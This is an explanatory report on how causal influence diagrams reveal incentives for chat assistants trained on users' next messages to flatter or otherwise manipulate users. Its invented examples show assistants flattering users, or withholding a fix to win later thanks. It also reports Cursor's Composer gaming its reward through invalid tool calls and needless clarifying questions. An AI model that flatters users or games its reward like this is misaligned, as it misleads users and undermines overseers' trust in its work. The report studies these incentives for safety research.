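# Rewards taken from a user's next message: what causal influence diagrams show about the incentive to control the user

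## How a causal influence diagram reveals an incentive

Developers train conversational AI models partly by reinforcement learning, in which each reply gets a numerical reward and training makes the kinds of reply that get high rewards more likely. The reward can come from people who rate replies or from a second model trained to imitate those raters. Some training schemes instead compute it from the user's next message. A reply can then get a higher reward either by solving the user's problem or by changing the user, who may write more warmly after being flattered or complain less after being persuaded that nothing was wrong.

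Developers can ask, before they train anything, whether a reward scheme gives a system an incentive to change the user. This is a question about cause and effect, and they can study it with a causal influence diagram, a graph of a decision-maker, its objective and the parts of the world that lie between the two. Decision analysts have drawn influence diagrams since the 1970s to help people make better choices. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used the diagrams to work out which things a machine learning system could gain from influencing, given its objective. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that this doesn't require a full understanding of the system's internal workings.

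### Nodes, arrows and functions

An agent here is any system that selects actions to raise its utility. In a causal influence diagram, a decision node represents what the agent chooses, a utility node represents the quantity its choices are meant to maximise, and chance nodes represent everything else. An arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y, so intervening to change X can change Y, but intervening to change Y doesn't change X. The arrows never form a loop.

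Arrows into a decision node are information links, which show what information the agent has when it chooses. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends a daily calorie intake to make its user as fit as possible. The right intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the program cannot measure. It has only the step count from a fitness tracker. The diagram therefore has arrows from activity to step count and to fitness, an arrow from intake to fitness, and one information link, from step count to intake.

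A structural causal influence model adds numbers to such a graph by giving every node except the decision a function. The function computes the node's value from the nodes with arrows into it and from a random input, which is independent of the other nodes' random inputs. The decision node gets its function from a policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes into a choice, possibly with some randomness. Once a policy is in place, every node has a probability distribution and the expected utility is a definite number. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

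Plain probabilities are enough to calculate expected utility, but the definition of an incentive also depends on what would have happened with the same user and the same random inputs if one variable had been different. Functions make it possible to answer that question.

### The variables of a conversation

Take a user who asks an assistant why a spreadsheet formula gives the wrong total.

| Symbol | Type of node | What it stands for | In the spreadsheet chat |
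|---|---|---|---|
| H | chance, observed | the conversation so far | the question and everything before it |
| A | decision | the assistant's reply | an explanation and a corrected formula |
| Z0 | chance, unobserved | the user's state before reading the reply | mood, beliefs, trust in the assistant |
| Z | chance, unobserved | the user's state after reading it | the same things, perhaps altered |
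| T | chance | the task result | whether the new formula gives the right total |
| M | chance | the user's next message | thanks, a complaint, a further question |
| R | utility | the reward | a number for the reply |

The information link runs from H to A. An arrow runs from Z0 to H because what the user has written reflects their state, and another runs from Z0 to Z because that state carries over from one message to the next. The reply affects both Z and T, and the question in H also affects T. The next message depends on T and Z because people report whether the formula worked, and their tone depends on how they feel and what they believe. Leaving out an arrow from Z to T is an assumption. A user who trusts the reply too much might paste the formula into the wrong column, and the diagram for that user should include the arrow.

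Nothing has yet been said about the arrows into R. Those are the designer's choice, and training schemes differ in them.

The numbers in this example are fictitious, and the calculations are original to this report, not published results. The assistant can send a plain reply or a flattering one. The plain reply leads to a working formula (T = 1) with probability 0.8 and leaves the user's state neutral (Z = 0, the same as Z0). The flattering reply focuses on praise, so the formula works with probability 0.6, but the user comes away pleased with themselves (Z = 1). The next message is a thank-you with probability 0.2 + 0.5T + 0.3Z. For now, R is 1 for a thank-you and 0 for anything else. The expected reward is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.60 for the plain reply and 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.80 for the flattering one, so the optimal policy is to flatter the user.

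### The instrumental control incentive

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses two conditions to distinguish a variable the agent gains by influencing from one that merely changes as a side effect. Controlling the variable must be useful to the agent, and the agent must be able to control it. Usefulness alone isn't enough. A chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, but if no move can bring that about, the possibility doesn't affect how the program plays. In the paper's running example, a lecturer who cares about test results decides whether to put a lecture online. Student illness affects the results, but the lecturer can't control it. Attendance also affects the results, and the lecturer's decision changes it, so attendance meets both conditions.

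The formal definition joins the two steps. Write X_a for the value that X would take if the agent chose a, and U_{X_a} for the utility that would follow if X had that value while everything else responded to the agent's actual choice. Let pa be the values of everything the agent observes. According to Everitt and colleagues, there is an instrumental control incentive on X in the context pa if, for all optimal policies,

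E[U_{X_a} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa].

One alternative choice a is enough, as the 2020 version of the definition spells out.

In words: let X respond as though the agent had chosen a, and let the rest of the world respond to what it really chose. If the expected utility moves, then the agent's influence on X was one of the channels through which its choice earned utility. (Statisticians call this a natural indirect effect.)

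In the spreadsheet chat, the optimal reply flatters the user and earns an expected reward of 0.80. If the user were instead in the neutral state that the plain reply would have left, Z = 0, and the flattering reply kept its weaker formula, the expected reward would drop to 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.50. Since 0.50 differs from 0.80, the model has an instrumental control incentive on Z. Flattery's advantage comes entirely from its effect on the user's state, because with Z held at 0 the flattering reply earns less than the plain one, 0.50 against 0.60.

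That calculation needed the functions, which nobody has for real users. The diagrams are practical because of a theorem that doesn't need the functions. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node.

One direction of the proof is short. If there is no such path, then either no chain of arrows leads from the decision to X, or none leads from X to a utility node. In the first case, X_a equals X for every a, so the substitution changes nothing. In the second, X may change, but the utility does not depend on it. Either way, the two expectations are equal for every choice of functions and every policy.

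For the other direction, suppose the path exists. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let every node along the path copy the node before it, and set all other nodes to 0. The only optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If the decision stays at 1 but X takes the value it would have had under 0, the utility falls to 0. So at least one model that fits the diagram has the incentive, and the arrows alone cannot rule it out.

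The published example closest to the chat is a recommender system that picks posts to get clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the diagram allows an incentive to control the influenced opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest, for example, that posts that stir strong emotions might raise the click rate because a more emotional user may be easier to predict. The opinions the user held beforehand also affect the clicks, but no arrow leads from the posts to those earlier opinions, so there is no incentive to control them.

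### What the diagram allows, what a model has, what a system does

A diagram that allows an incentive does not establish that the system will manipulate people, for two reasons. The first is that a particular model may lack an incentive its diagram allows, as the spreadsheet numbers show (own derivation). If the diagram stays the same but the weight of Z in the probability of a thank-you is set to zero, users thank the assistant when the formula works and are indifferent to praise. The diagram still allows the incentive because Z could have mattered, but this model has none.

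With a weight of 0.05, the plain reply still has an expected reward of 0.60 and the flattering one now has 0.55, so the optimal policy is the plain reply. If the plain reply's better formula were combined with a flattered user, the expected reward would be 0.65. Because that differs from 0.60, this model has an instrumental control incentive on Z by the definition, even though its best reply leaves the user's state alone. The incentive exists because the assistant can change Z and the reward is sensitive to Z, but flattery lowers the reward through T by more than it raises it through Z.

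Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, defines a form of intent that is stricter than an incentive and separates the two cases. An agent intends to influence X if, without that influence, its policy would do no better than the alternative it passed over. With a weight of 0.3, flattery without its effect on the user earns 0.50, less than the plain reply's 0.60, so the agent chooses flattery for its effect on Z. With a weight of 0.05, the agent has no such intent. The path criterion is the same for intent as for the incentive, so a diagram does not distinguish them.

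The other gap is between a model and a trained system. The definition refers to optimal policies, but training may stop far from any optimum or never try the reply that would have exploited the user. Only experiments can settle whether a trained system acts on an incentive. Carey adds that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows it. He suspects that a measure-theoretic proof is possible, similar to the known result that when a graph allows variables to be dependent, they are dependent in almost all models.

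### Side effects

An agent can also change a variable without gaining anything from the change. A recommender may show persuasive videos simply because the user would have clicked on them anyway, so the persuasion is a side effect. The instrumental control incentive is defined to exclude such side effects. Even if all optimal policies shift X in the same direction, there is no instrumental control incentive on X if no path runs from X to a utility node. Carey introduces the impact incentive to cover both side effects and influence that benefits the agent. A diagram allows an impact incentive on X whenever X and some utility node are both downstream of the decision, even if no path runs from X to that node.

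A designer who removes every path from Z to R removes the incentive to control the user's state, but that state may still drift. Carey and colleagues warn of a related problem with proxies. If another variable on a path to the reward moves together with Z, an incentive to control that variable can produce much the same replies as an incentive to control Z would.

Influence can also run from the world to the decision. A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, some change to that variable would change the decision.

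### Limits of the method

If the diagram has no path of the kind the criterion requires, there is certainly no incentive to control the variable. If it has one, an incentive is possible but not proven, and the criterion doesn't measure how strong it would be. A path that carries a hundredth of the reward looks the same as one that carries nearly all of it. Strength is hard to measure because the definition combines two incompatible situations, in that the user has read the flattering reply but is in the state that the plain reply would have produced. Carey notes that no experiment can observe such combinations, so any estimate from data rests on further assumptions.

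The method also requires knowing the causal structure. Everitt and colleagues consider this less of a burden than usual for a training set-up, because many of the arrows follow from the designer's own decisions. Causal relationships that change over time are difficult to draw.

Even when analysts agree on the facts, whether a diagram shows an incentive can depend on what they count as the decision and the utility. Carey's example, which he credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is a Q-learner, a program that learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring in each state and then takes the action with the highest estimate. If the whole program is treated as an agent that maximises reward, a path runs from its action through the next state of the world to the reward. That path disappears if only the action-picking part is treated as the agent, with the estimate as its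 utility, because the estimate depends only on the current state and the action. The program is physically the same in both diagrams, and any harm it does to the next state is just as finely tuned to the reward. A missing path is therefore reassuring only if the diagram puts the utility where the training pressure comes from.

### From many turns to one decision

The analysis so far covers a single decision, but a conversation contains many. The usual remedy is to study one reply at a time. Earlier replies are already part of H. The analyst fixes a policy for later replies, which turns them into chance nodes, so for the current reply, the assistant's future behaviour is part of the environment, like the user's.

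The incentive at one decision can depend on the policy at another. Carey illustrates this with a combination lock that opens on 9-9. The agent has an incentive to control the second digit if it chose 9 first, but not if it chose 8, because the lock will then stay shut whatever comes next. He therefore distinguishes incentives that exist under all policies for the other decisions from those that exist under some, and makes the same distinction for optimal policies only. If we turn every other decision into a chance node and no path then leads from the remaining decision through X to a utility node, none of these versions of the incentive can occur. If there is such a path, it shows only that some policy for the other decisions would make X worth controlling.

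The diagram extends to the later turns of a chat. The user's state Z becomes the next turn's Z0, the message M becomes part of the next H, and each later reply earns its own reward. Whether those later rewards count as utility for the present reply depends on how the training procedure assigns credit.

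## A fixed reward model compared with the user's next message

The simplest way to train an assistant is to give each reply one reward and ignore everything that happens afterwards. Even then, the source of the reward matters. When the reward is based on the user's next message, the reply affects the reward through its effect on the user. A reward model instead scores the text of the reply directly, although the training code may be almost the same in both cases.

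### Scoring the text of the reply

To build a reward model, a developer shows people pairs of replies to the same request, records which reply they prefer, and trains a model to give that reply the higher score. The developer then stops updating the reward model, which makes it a fixed function r. In single-turn training, the assistant gets a conversation H from a stored collection and writes a reply A, which the reward model scores as R = r(H, A). Training updates the assistant on that score and moves on to the next conversation.

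The diagram for this scheme has an information link from H to A and arrows from both H and A into R. Usually nobody reads the reply during training, but the diagram can keep the user's state Z, the task result T and the next message M to show what would happen if somebody did. None of these three has an arrow into R. The only directed path from the reply to the reward is A → R, so by the path criterion there is no instrumental control incentive on Z.

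The raters' opinions do shape the reward, since they determined the function r. But the raters gave those opinions before this training began, and no reply the assistant writes now can change them. (That stops being true if the developer keeps training the reward model on users' replies.)

The same criterion rules out an incentive on T, which is less desirable (own derivation). The assistant gains by writing an explanation that the reward model scores highly, whether or not the spreadsheet formula then gives the right total. A good reward model can often predict from the text whether a formula will work, but it receives no information about the actual result.

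Everitt and colleagues propose a redesign of this kind for the recommender system that picks posts to get clicks. The designer rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of for real clicks. Changing the user's opinions then does not affect the reward. The system still has an incentive to control the predicted clicks, so it still picks posts the user would like. The prediction has to be about the original user, not one whom earlier posts have changed. One way they suggest to ensure this is to train the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it on its own.

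### Waiting for the user's answer

Now suppose that the reward depends only on the next message. The arrows from H and A into R disappear, and an arrow from M to R takes their place. Two directed paths lead from the reply to the reward:

- A → T → M → R: the reply solves the problem, and the user reports that it did.
- A → Z → M → R: the reply changes the user's state, and the user writes a different message because of it.

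The second path is hard to avoid when people give the feedback. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that a person has to observe a system's behaviour before judging it, so the behaviour can influence the person, and the system can get better feedback by using that influence. They add that the effect is stronger in longer interactions, but the incentive exists even in a single-step interaction.

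A small example shows how the two paths can conflict. The numbers are invented, and the calculations are this report's own. A user shows the assistant a schedule for moving house in which the van arrives a day before the keys do. The assistant can point out the mistake and fix it, or it can praise the schedule and leave it unchanged. Z is the user's state after reading the reply, either content or uneasy. A content user writes thanks with probability 0.8, and an uneasy user does so with probability 0.3. R is 1 for thanks and 0 for any other message.

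The honest reply leaves the user content with probability 0.4, because few people enjoy hearing that their plan has a flaw. It also repairs the schedule, which raises the chance of thanks by 0.15 through T. The flattering reply leaves the user content with probability 0.9 and adds nothing through T.

| | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of thanks from the user's state | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 |
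| Added through the task result | 0.15 | 0 |
| Expected reward | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The optimal policy is to flatter. If the flattering reply and the unrepaired schedule stayed the same but Z took the value it would have had after the honest reply, the expected reward would drop from 0.75 to 0.50, so there is an incentive on Z. The flattering reply also meets Carey's stricter test for intent, because without its effect on the user's state it would have a lower expected reward than the honest reply (0.50 against 0.65).

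There is also an incentive on T. If the flattering reply came with a repaired schedule, its expected reward would rise from 0.75 to 0.90. So training on thanks rewards real help, but in this example a good mood adds more to the expected reward (0.25) than a repaired schedule does (0.15).

The honest reply would have a higher expected reward than flattery if the assistant reported the mistake kindly enough to leave the user content more than 60% of the time. At 70%, for example, its expected reward would be 0.80. The incentive to control Z, the user's state, would remain, and the kinder wording would be one of its effects. Most people would welcome that wording as tact, so it is hard to call the incentive simply a fault to remove.

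### Which part of the user's state to protect

The arrow from T to M is shorthand, because the schedule affects the message only through the user. The user has to compare the van's arrival with the date for the keys, see that they now match, and say so. The useful path therefore also runs through the user's mind, and a designer who wanted no path through the user would have to cut both paths.

If the designer could hold everything the user thinks and feels at what it would have been after the honest reply, the user would write the same message whatever the assistant sent, so the message would provide no training signal. The table shows the expected rewards when the designer holds different parts of the user fixed in this way (own derivation).

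| Held at its value under the honest reply | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Whether the user is content | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Everything the user thinks and feels | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The honest reply gets the higher reward only in the middle row. To get this result, the designer has to split the user's state into a part that is allowed to carry the signal and a part that is not.

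*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the state of the world into a robust part and a delicate part. A part is delicate if it is both subtle, meaning it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action on it can easily have bad results. A person's political beliefs are one example from the paper. The toy diagram roughly follows this split. Z, the user's contentment, is the delicate part, and the arrow from T to M represents what the user notices about the result.

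Contentment seems to fit the definition. Nobody can write down how content a person ought to be after learning that the van will come a day early, and flattery easily raises contentment. Farquhar and his co-authors list several reasons why a state can be subtle. For example, people may have no ethical ranking of its values, or designers may be unable to describe the ranking they have. The law may also forbid rewarding the state, as it might with the market price of an asset that a trading system could influence.

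Another of their reasons is that a reward may be unenforceable. If the delicate state is the physical machinery that computes the reward, a system that alters the machinery may also remove the penalty for doing so. They have hardware and software in mind, but when the reward comes from the user's next message, the user is also part of the machinery. A user won over by flattery is unlikely to send the complaint that would have penalized it.

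Leaving the delicate state out of the reward function doesn't help. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an incentive can still arise when the delicate state interacts with the rest of the world, and the moving schedule is an example. Its reward function depends only on whether a message contains thanks and does not include contentment.

Beliefs are harder to classify than moods. The honest reply works by changing a belief, since the user thought the schedule was sound and learns that it isn't. If the designer counts all beliefs as delicate, this correction belongs to the delicate part instead of the useful path. If the designer counts none of them as delicate, a reply that persuades the user that the flawed schedule is fine counts as a success. One possible compromise (own suggestion) is to look at how the belief changed. A belief formed by checking the dates would belong to the useful path,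 and one formed because the assistant sounded confident would belong to the delicate part. In practice the two are mixed, since people often accept a correction because they trust whoever made it. The message "thanks, that's great" is also the same in both cases.

Deciding whether a user's mood or their trust in the assistant is off limits requires a judgement about what the assistant may do to people. A causal diagram can show what follows from a given boundary, but it does not determine where the boundary should be.

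### OpenClaw-RL

In *OpenClaw-RL* (March 2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues turned the next message into a reward for a working assistant. Their system can train OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, while its owner uses it. After each action, the assistant receives what they call the next state, which is either a reply from the user or the output of a tool such as a search or a terminal command. They argue that existing systems use the next state only as context for the next action, although it already contains an evaluation of the last one.

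Four processes run side by side, so none has to wait for the others. One serves the assistant, another is the environment (the user's own device), a third judges replies, and the fourth updates the model's weights. The user's next request contains their reaction to the previous reply, and the system sends the reply and the reaction to the judge as a pair. The system does not train on auxiliary requests, such as those for organising the assistant's memory.

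The judge is a language model that reads the reply and the next state, then returns +1 for good, −1 for bad or 0 for neutral. The system can ask it several times and take the majority vote, although the published settings list three votes for agents that operate graphical interfaces and one elsewhere. Under the judge's instructions, a reply is good if the user moves on or says thanks, or if a tool returns a result without an error. It is bad if the user repeats the request, rephrases it or wants a correction. An unrelated follow-up is neutral. In a blog post on the project, Wang, Chen and colleagues describe the next message as the judgement, so that a correction means the last turn was bad and continued engagement means it was good.

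These scores go straight into training. Write r for the score of a reply and ρ for the probability that the current model gives the reply, divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. Training raises the quantity

min(ρr, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28) · r),

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. A score of +1 makes the reply more likely until ρ reaches 1.28, and a score of −1 makes it less likely until ρ falls to 0.8. At 0 nothing happens. The limits keep a single batch of messages from changing the model too much. The general recipe also has a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, but Wang and colleagues set its weight to zero in their experiments with personal assistants. Each reply is credited only with its own score, which matters for the question of later turns.

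The diagram is close to that of the moving schedule. The main difference is an extra arrow from A to R, because the judge also reads the reply. If every message other than thanks earned −1 instead of 0, the flattering reply would still score higher, with an expected score of 0.50 against 0.30 for the honest one (own derivation).

| Training scheme | Arrows into R | Path from the reply through the user's state to R | Path from the reply through the task result to R |
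|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model, single turn | H, A | No | No |
| Toy next-message reward | M | Yes | Yes |
| OpenClaw-RL, user's reply | A, M | Yes | Yes, if the user can tell |
| OpenClaw-RL, tool result | A, tool result | No | Yes |

The extra arrow could help, because a judge that reads "what a brilliant schedule" might recognise the praise as empty and not give it a high score. But the judge is instructed to use the next state as evidence of whether the reply met the user's intent, and the printed prompt contains only the reply and the next state, not the conversation before them. A judge with that prompt never sees the original schedule, so it can't detect that the keys arrive late unless the reply or the next message mentions it. Even a much better judge would leave the path through the user in place. Ward and colleagues similarly argue that when a helper system advises a person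 on what feedback to give, the person's preferences still lie on a path from the behaviour to the feedback, and the system being trained gains a further incentive to deceive the helper.

When a turn ends in a tool result instead of a user message, such as terminal output showing whether a command succeeded, the score does not depend on what the user feels, so that turn's reward gives no incentive to control the user's state. The assistant might still learn to favour commands that rarely fail, but that would be a problem with the task reward.

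In the paper's general-agent experiments, the next state came from the environment, not a user. Wang and colleagues compared training on the final outcome alone with training that added the judge's score for each step. The added scores raised performance from 0.17 to 0.30 for agents that call tools and from 0.31 to 0.33 for agents that use graphical interfaces. So the next state can be a useful training signal even when no person is involved.

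Wang and colleagues used simulated users for the personal assistant. In one setting, a language model played a student who wanted help with school mathematics problems but did not want the answers to look AI-written. In another, it played a teacher who wanted specific, friendly comments on homework. The assistant was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and training updated it after every 16 samples. The same language model that played the user then scored how well the assistant's first answer to each problem fitted that user's preference.

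In the student setting, the untrained assistant scored 0.17. With the judge's scores alone, it scored 0.25 after eight updates and 0.23 after sixteen, which Wang and colleagues call a marginal improvement. A second method, which turns the next message into a hint about a better reply, reached 0.72 after sixteen updates, and the two methods together reached 0.81. In the teacher setting, The Decoder reports a rise from 0.22 to 0.90 after eight training steps.

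Only the 0.25 and the 0.23 come from using the diagram's scheme alone. They suggest that a score from the next message, without other training signals, did little to teach the assistant good habits over such a short run, and presumably little to teach it bad ones. Both figures measure how well the replies fitted a stated preference, so they cannot show whether the assistant also learned to influence the user's mood.

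The simulated users make the results even harder to apply to people. Under the printed instructions, the simulated teacher must act as if it had not read the homework, must not mention numbers or steps, and must ask for friendlier comments until they are friendly enough. It can therefore complain about tone but can't report that a mark is wrong. The simulated student is not allowed to solve the problems itself. In the diagram, the path through T is therefore weak where T means getting the mathematics right, and the next message mostly reflects whether the user likes the style of the reply.

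The examples from the teacher setting are consistent with this. Before training, the assistant's whole comment on one piece of homework was "Correct. Well done!" After training, it called the pupil's approach fantastic and went through the calculation step by step. Another comment after training told the pupil that many students miss the step of converting weeks to days, and added several emoji. The simulated teacher had asked for this style, so the change isn't evidence of manipulation, but it does show how quickly replies can get warmer when the next message comes from someone who wants warmth. The pupil who would read the comments isn't on the path to the reward, so any effect on the pupil is a side effect.

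### A system with real users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with AI features, trains its coding model on the behaviour of real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company deploys a version of the model, combines users' responses into reward signals, updates the weights and tests the new version before releasing it. They use real people because the person using a computer is much harder to simulate than the computer itself.

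In a comparison that randomly assigned users to models, the newer model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and its users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. Jackson and colleagues report the drop in dissatisfied messages as a test result and don't say whether such messages were part of the reward. If they were, then according to the diagram, the drop could mean either that the code got better or that the model got better at keeping users satisfied with the same code. The increase in edits kept is evidence that the code got better, but it isn't conclusive, since a user who trusts the model too much may also keep a bad edit.

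Composer did learn to avoid bad rewards in other ways. At first the company discarded examples with invalid tool calls, and the model learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The company found the second problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward.

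Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to sustain with real users than in a simulated benchmark, because people who are trying to get something done are less forgiving. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must lead to a better model, and every attempt to cheat becomes a kind of bug report. That seems right for broken tool calls, which users notice. The argument is less convincing for the path through Z, because a programmer who wrongly believes the code is sound has no bug to report yet and may well send a friendly message.

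### What a fixed reward model leaves open

A fixed reward model can still favour flattery. Suppose it gives the flattering reply to the moving schedule a score of 0.7 and the honest one 0.6 (again fictitious numbers). Training then favours the flattering reply, and a user who reads it ends up content with probability 0.9, as before. If Z instead took the value it would have had after the honest reply, the score would still be 0.7. There is therefore no instrumental control incentive on Z, even though the user still gets the same flattering reply and the van still comes a day early.

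A reward model can learn to favor flattery from the people who trained it. They read the replies before comparing them, so a flattering reply could influence them as it influences a user. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flaws in their rewards, explains that raters may systematically prefer replies that affirm their views, and that the reward model learns this association and scores agreement more highly. The reward model's predictions then already include the effect of flattery on a reader, which is the problem that the condition on predicted clicks was meant to prevent.

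Training a language model against such a reward model can then strengthen the bias. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of the truth, increases when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the high-scoring replies that the language model would have written before this stage of training. Suppose that 20 of 100 replies written before this stage are sycophantic, but 4 of the 10 highest-scoring replies are. Training that favours those ten will push the rate up from 20% towards 40% (own illustration). If only one of the ten were sycophantic, the same training would push the rate down.

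The direction therefore depends on the comparison data, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, also stresses. The data seem to favor agreement less consistently than is usually assumed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences with a grader that took into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The pressure to agree varied with the subject and with how the raters had worked. The same paper cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which people could prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships, so sycophancy remains a concern for some kinds of conversation.

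Both schemes can reward flattery, but they differ in which other behaviors training can reinforce (own derivation). A fixed reward model can only reward replies that it already scores highly, so training won't reinforce a new way of making users feel good if the model gives it a low score. A next-message reward reinforces anything that brings in more thanks, including tricks that no rater ever saw. But if users grow tired of praise and start to complain about it, the next-message reward falls, while the fixed model keeps scoring praise as it did before.

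The user's state can still drift as a side effect, so in their account of delicate states, Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the incentive leads to safe results only if the state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed the right way in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that a person's political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, since most people can think for themselves and are influenced in many directions.

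This may not hold for someone who consults one assistant every day. The influences then come from a single source and may all push the user in the same direction, even if training doesn't reward the assistant for where the user ends up. Farquhar and colleagues call proving that a state is stable an open challenge, but one ordinary behaviour with bad results is enough to show that it isn't. Praising every plan a user brings might be such a behaviour.

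## Blocking credit from later turns

When someone uses the same assistant every day, a change in their mood, beliefs or habits can affect the rewards for many later replies. Developers can use a one-turn objective, which credits each reply only with the reward for its own turn, so that those later rewards don't count towards the reply that caused the change. OpenClaw-RL does this. Training then doesn't reward influence on the user that raises only the rewards of later turns, but it still rewards influence that raises the reward taken from the user's very next message.

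### Two turns in one diagram

The two-turn diagram adds a second exchange to the diagram for the next-message reward and numbers each variable by its turn. The user's state Z1 carries over into Z2, and A1 and M1 become part of the history H2. H2 affects the second reply A2. It also affects the second task result T2, because it contains the user's new request. As before, a fixed policy for the second reply makes A2 a chance node.

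The first reply still reaches the first reward by the same two paths, through the task result and through the user's state. Ten paths lead from the first reply to the second reward (own derivation). One goes directly from the first user state to the second: A1 → Z1 → Z2 → M2 → R2. The other nine run through the history, and any beginning in the left column of this table can join any ending in the right column.

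| From the first reply to H2 | From H2 to the second reward |
|---|---|
| A1 → H2 | H2 → T2 → M2 → R2 |
| A1 → T1 → M1 → H2 | H2 → A2 → T2 → M2 → R2 |
| A1 → Z1 → M1 → H2 | H2 → A2 → Z2 → M2 → R2 |

For example, a first reply might put the user at ease and lead them to ask an easier question, which the assistant then answers well. This is the path A1 → Z1 → M1 → H2 → A2 → T2 → M2 → R2.

Under a one-turn objective, R2 is no longer a utility node for the first reply. The ten paths to R2 no longer count, so by the path criterion the first reply has no control incentive on Z2 or anything else in the second turn. Both paths to R1 remain, including A1 → Z1 → M1 → R1, so the first reply still has an incentive to control the user's state within its own turn. The second reply likewise has an incentive to control Z2, because Z2 affects R2.

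*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result for an agent that takes many steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning allows a control incentive on every later state and reward, whereas a one-step objective allows one only on the state that the action immediately produces and the rewards for that step. In a chat, that state includes the user's mood and beliefs after reading the reply.

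### Why stopping gradients does not help within a turn

Training changes a model's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest, which is called the gradient. Programmers can stop the gradient at a quantity by having the software treat that quantity as a constant when it computes derivatives. With the usual training method, stopping the gradient at the user's state has no effect, so it doesn't keep the assistant from learning to influence that state (own derivation).

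Write π(a|H) for the probability that the model gives reply a, and Q(H, a) for the average reward of that reply. The average covers everything that can follow the reply:

Q(H, a) = Σ P(z | H, a) · P(t | H, a) · P(m | z, t) · R(m),

where the sum runs over all user states z, task results t and messages m. The expected reward is the sum of π(a|H) · Q(H, a) over all replies. Only π depends on the model's parameters, because how a user responds to a given text doesn't depend on which model wrote it. Since ∇π = π ∇ log π, the gradient of the expected reward is

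E[R ∇ log π(A|H)].

The only derivative in this expression is that of the reply's log-probability. To estimate the expression, the software needs the reply, its probability and the reward. It never computes a derivative through the user, so there is none to stop, and R already includes the reply's effect on the user.

In the moving-schedule example, suppose the model flatters with probability p and a single parameter sets the log-odds of p. The gradient is then p(1 − p) × 0.10, where 0.10 is the difference between how often the user thanks the model for flattery (0.75) and for honesty (0.65). Training uses only these rates, so it favors flattery whatever the reasons for the thanks.

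Stopping gradients does make a difference if the developer replaces the user with a simulation made of smooth functions and computes derivatives through it. Let w be the share of the reply devoted to praise, with the rest devoted to repairing the schedule. The simulated user's contentment is z = 0.4 + 0.5w, the repair is t = 1 − w, and the chance of thanks is 0.3 + 0.5z + 0.15t. This gives 0.65 for no praise and 0.75 for nothing but praise, as before. The derivative with respect to w is

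0.5 × 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.10,

so training adds praise. If the programmer stops the gradient at z, the first term disappears, the derivative becomes −0.15, and training removes praise. The simulation makes this possible because it keeps the contribution of z separate, whereas a real thank-you arrives as a single number.

Few chat systems train by passing gradients through a simulated user. Words are discrete, so gradients can't pass through the text a simulated user reads and writes unless the developer substitutes a smooth approximation. The simulated users in the OpenClaw-RL experiments were language models that read and wrote text, so stopping gradients would have made no difference there.

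Blocking credit from later turns differs from stopping a gradient because it changes the reward assigned to a reply, and therefore what the model learns. Ordinary training multiplies ∇ log π(A1|H1) by R1 + R2, while a one-turn objective multiplies it by R1 alone.

### A reply that holds something back

Suppose the assistant has a third way to answer the user with the moving schedule. It can say there is a problem with the van, promise a solution and hold back the corrected schedule until the next message. The promise leaves the user content with probability 0.6, and nothing is repaired yet, so the chance of thanks is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. When the user asks for the solution and gets it, they are certain to be content, and their relief raises the chance of thanks to 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95. After either of the other replies, the user moves on to a new question, gets an honest answer and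 writes thanks with probability 0.65. These numbers are also made up, and the calculations are this report's own.

| First reply | Reward now | Reward next turn | Two-turn total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| Flattering | 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.40 |
| Withholding | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.55 |

Training on both turns favours withholding. The extra 0.30 in the second turn comes entirely from the user's mood, since all three second replies solve the problem they address. With a one-turn objective, withholding has the lowest reward and flattery the highest. Blocking credit from the second turn therefore replaces one manipulation with another, and the honest reply isn't optimal under either objective.

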